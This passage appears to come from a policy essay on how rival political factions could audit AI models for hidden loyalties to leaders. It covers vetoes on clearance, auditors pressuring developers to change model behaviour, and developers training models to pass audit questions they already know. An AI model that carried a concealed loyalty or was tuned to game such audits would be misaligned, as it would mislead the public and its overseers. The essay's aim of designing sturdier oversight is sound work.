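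#### Withholding clearance as a weapon

B's auditors might refuse to clear a harmless model because its developer's chief executive gives money to A, or because a rival developer gives money to B. A few months' delay could lose the developer a major contract. Because the clearance rule allows these refusals, the remedy has to come from somewhere else.

A neutral tie-breaker is the best answer if the dispute goes to that person automatically after a fixed time. Written reasons would help the tie-breaker see whether the refusal rested on evidence. In the meantime, a department could use the model for work where a hidden loyalty would do little harm, such as translating public documents, but not for intelligence analysis.

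A faction could also use its veto to change the model. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that the access that lets a government check a model for hidden loyalties also lets it shape the model's behaviour. The Foundation is concerned about the executive branch, but a faction with a veto would have similar power. The faction's auditors could refuse to clear the model until it described their leader more kindly, and a developer in a hurry might agree. Publishing every change that auditors request would make such demands riskier, but it would not stop a developer from guessing what the auditors wanted and making the change before anyone asked.

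#### Reports that only one faction signs

Many readers would dismiss a report signed only by B's auditors as an attack on A's leader. If a 3–3 team published two contradictory reports, the public might keep the beliefs it already had. The four-vote rule avoids this by keeping the accusation private, but it keeps true accusations private too.

Repeatable tests are a better answer. If B's report includes its questions for the model, the comparison politicians and the scoring method, a university or a rival company can run the test again. Brundage and colleagues recommend transparent and reproducible procedures wherever possible. They also warn that companies might game the criteria. A developer that knows the questions could train the model to pass, so auditors could publish some questions and withhold others for the next audit.

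One auditor's signature on the other side's report would probably persuade more readers than any method, so the rules should let individual auditors sign either report. But this gives each faction another reason to choose auditors who will never sign the other side's report. Protection from removal helps auditors already on the team, but it does not affect who gets chosen.

#### A principal with friends on both sides

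None of these designs works unless at least one auditor wants to pursue the suspicion, and perhaps nobody will if a developer's chief executive funds both factions. Automatically publishing staff findings helps a little, because staff can investigate someone neither faction would name, though they might need permission to start.

Forethought's recommendation to use several independent groups would do more to solve this, because the chief executive would have to influence all of them. The groups would need their own access to the model and funding from outside its developer.
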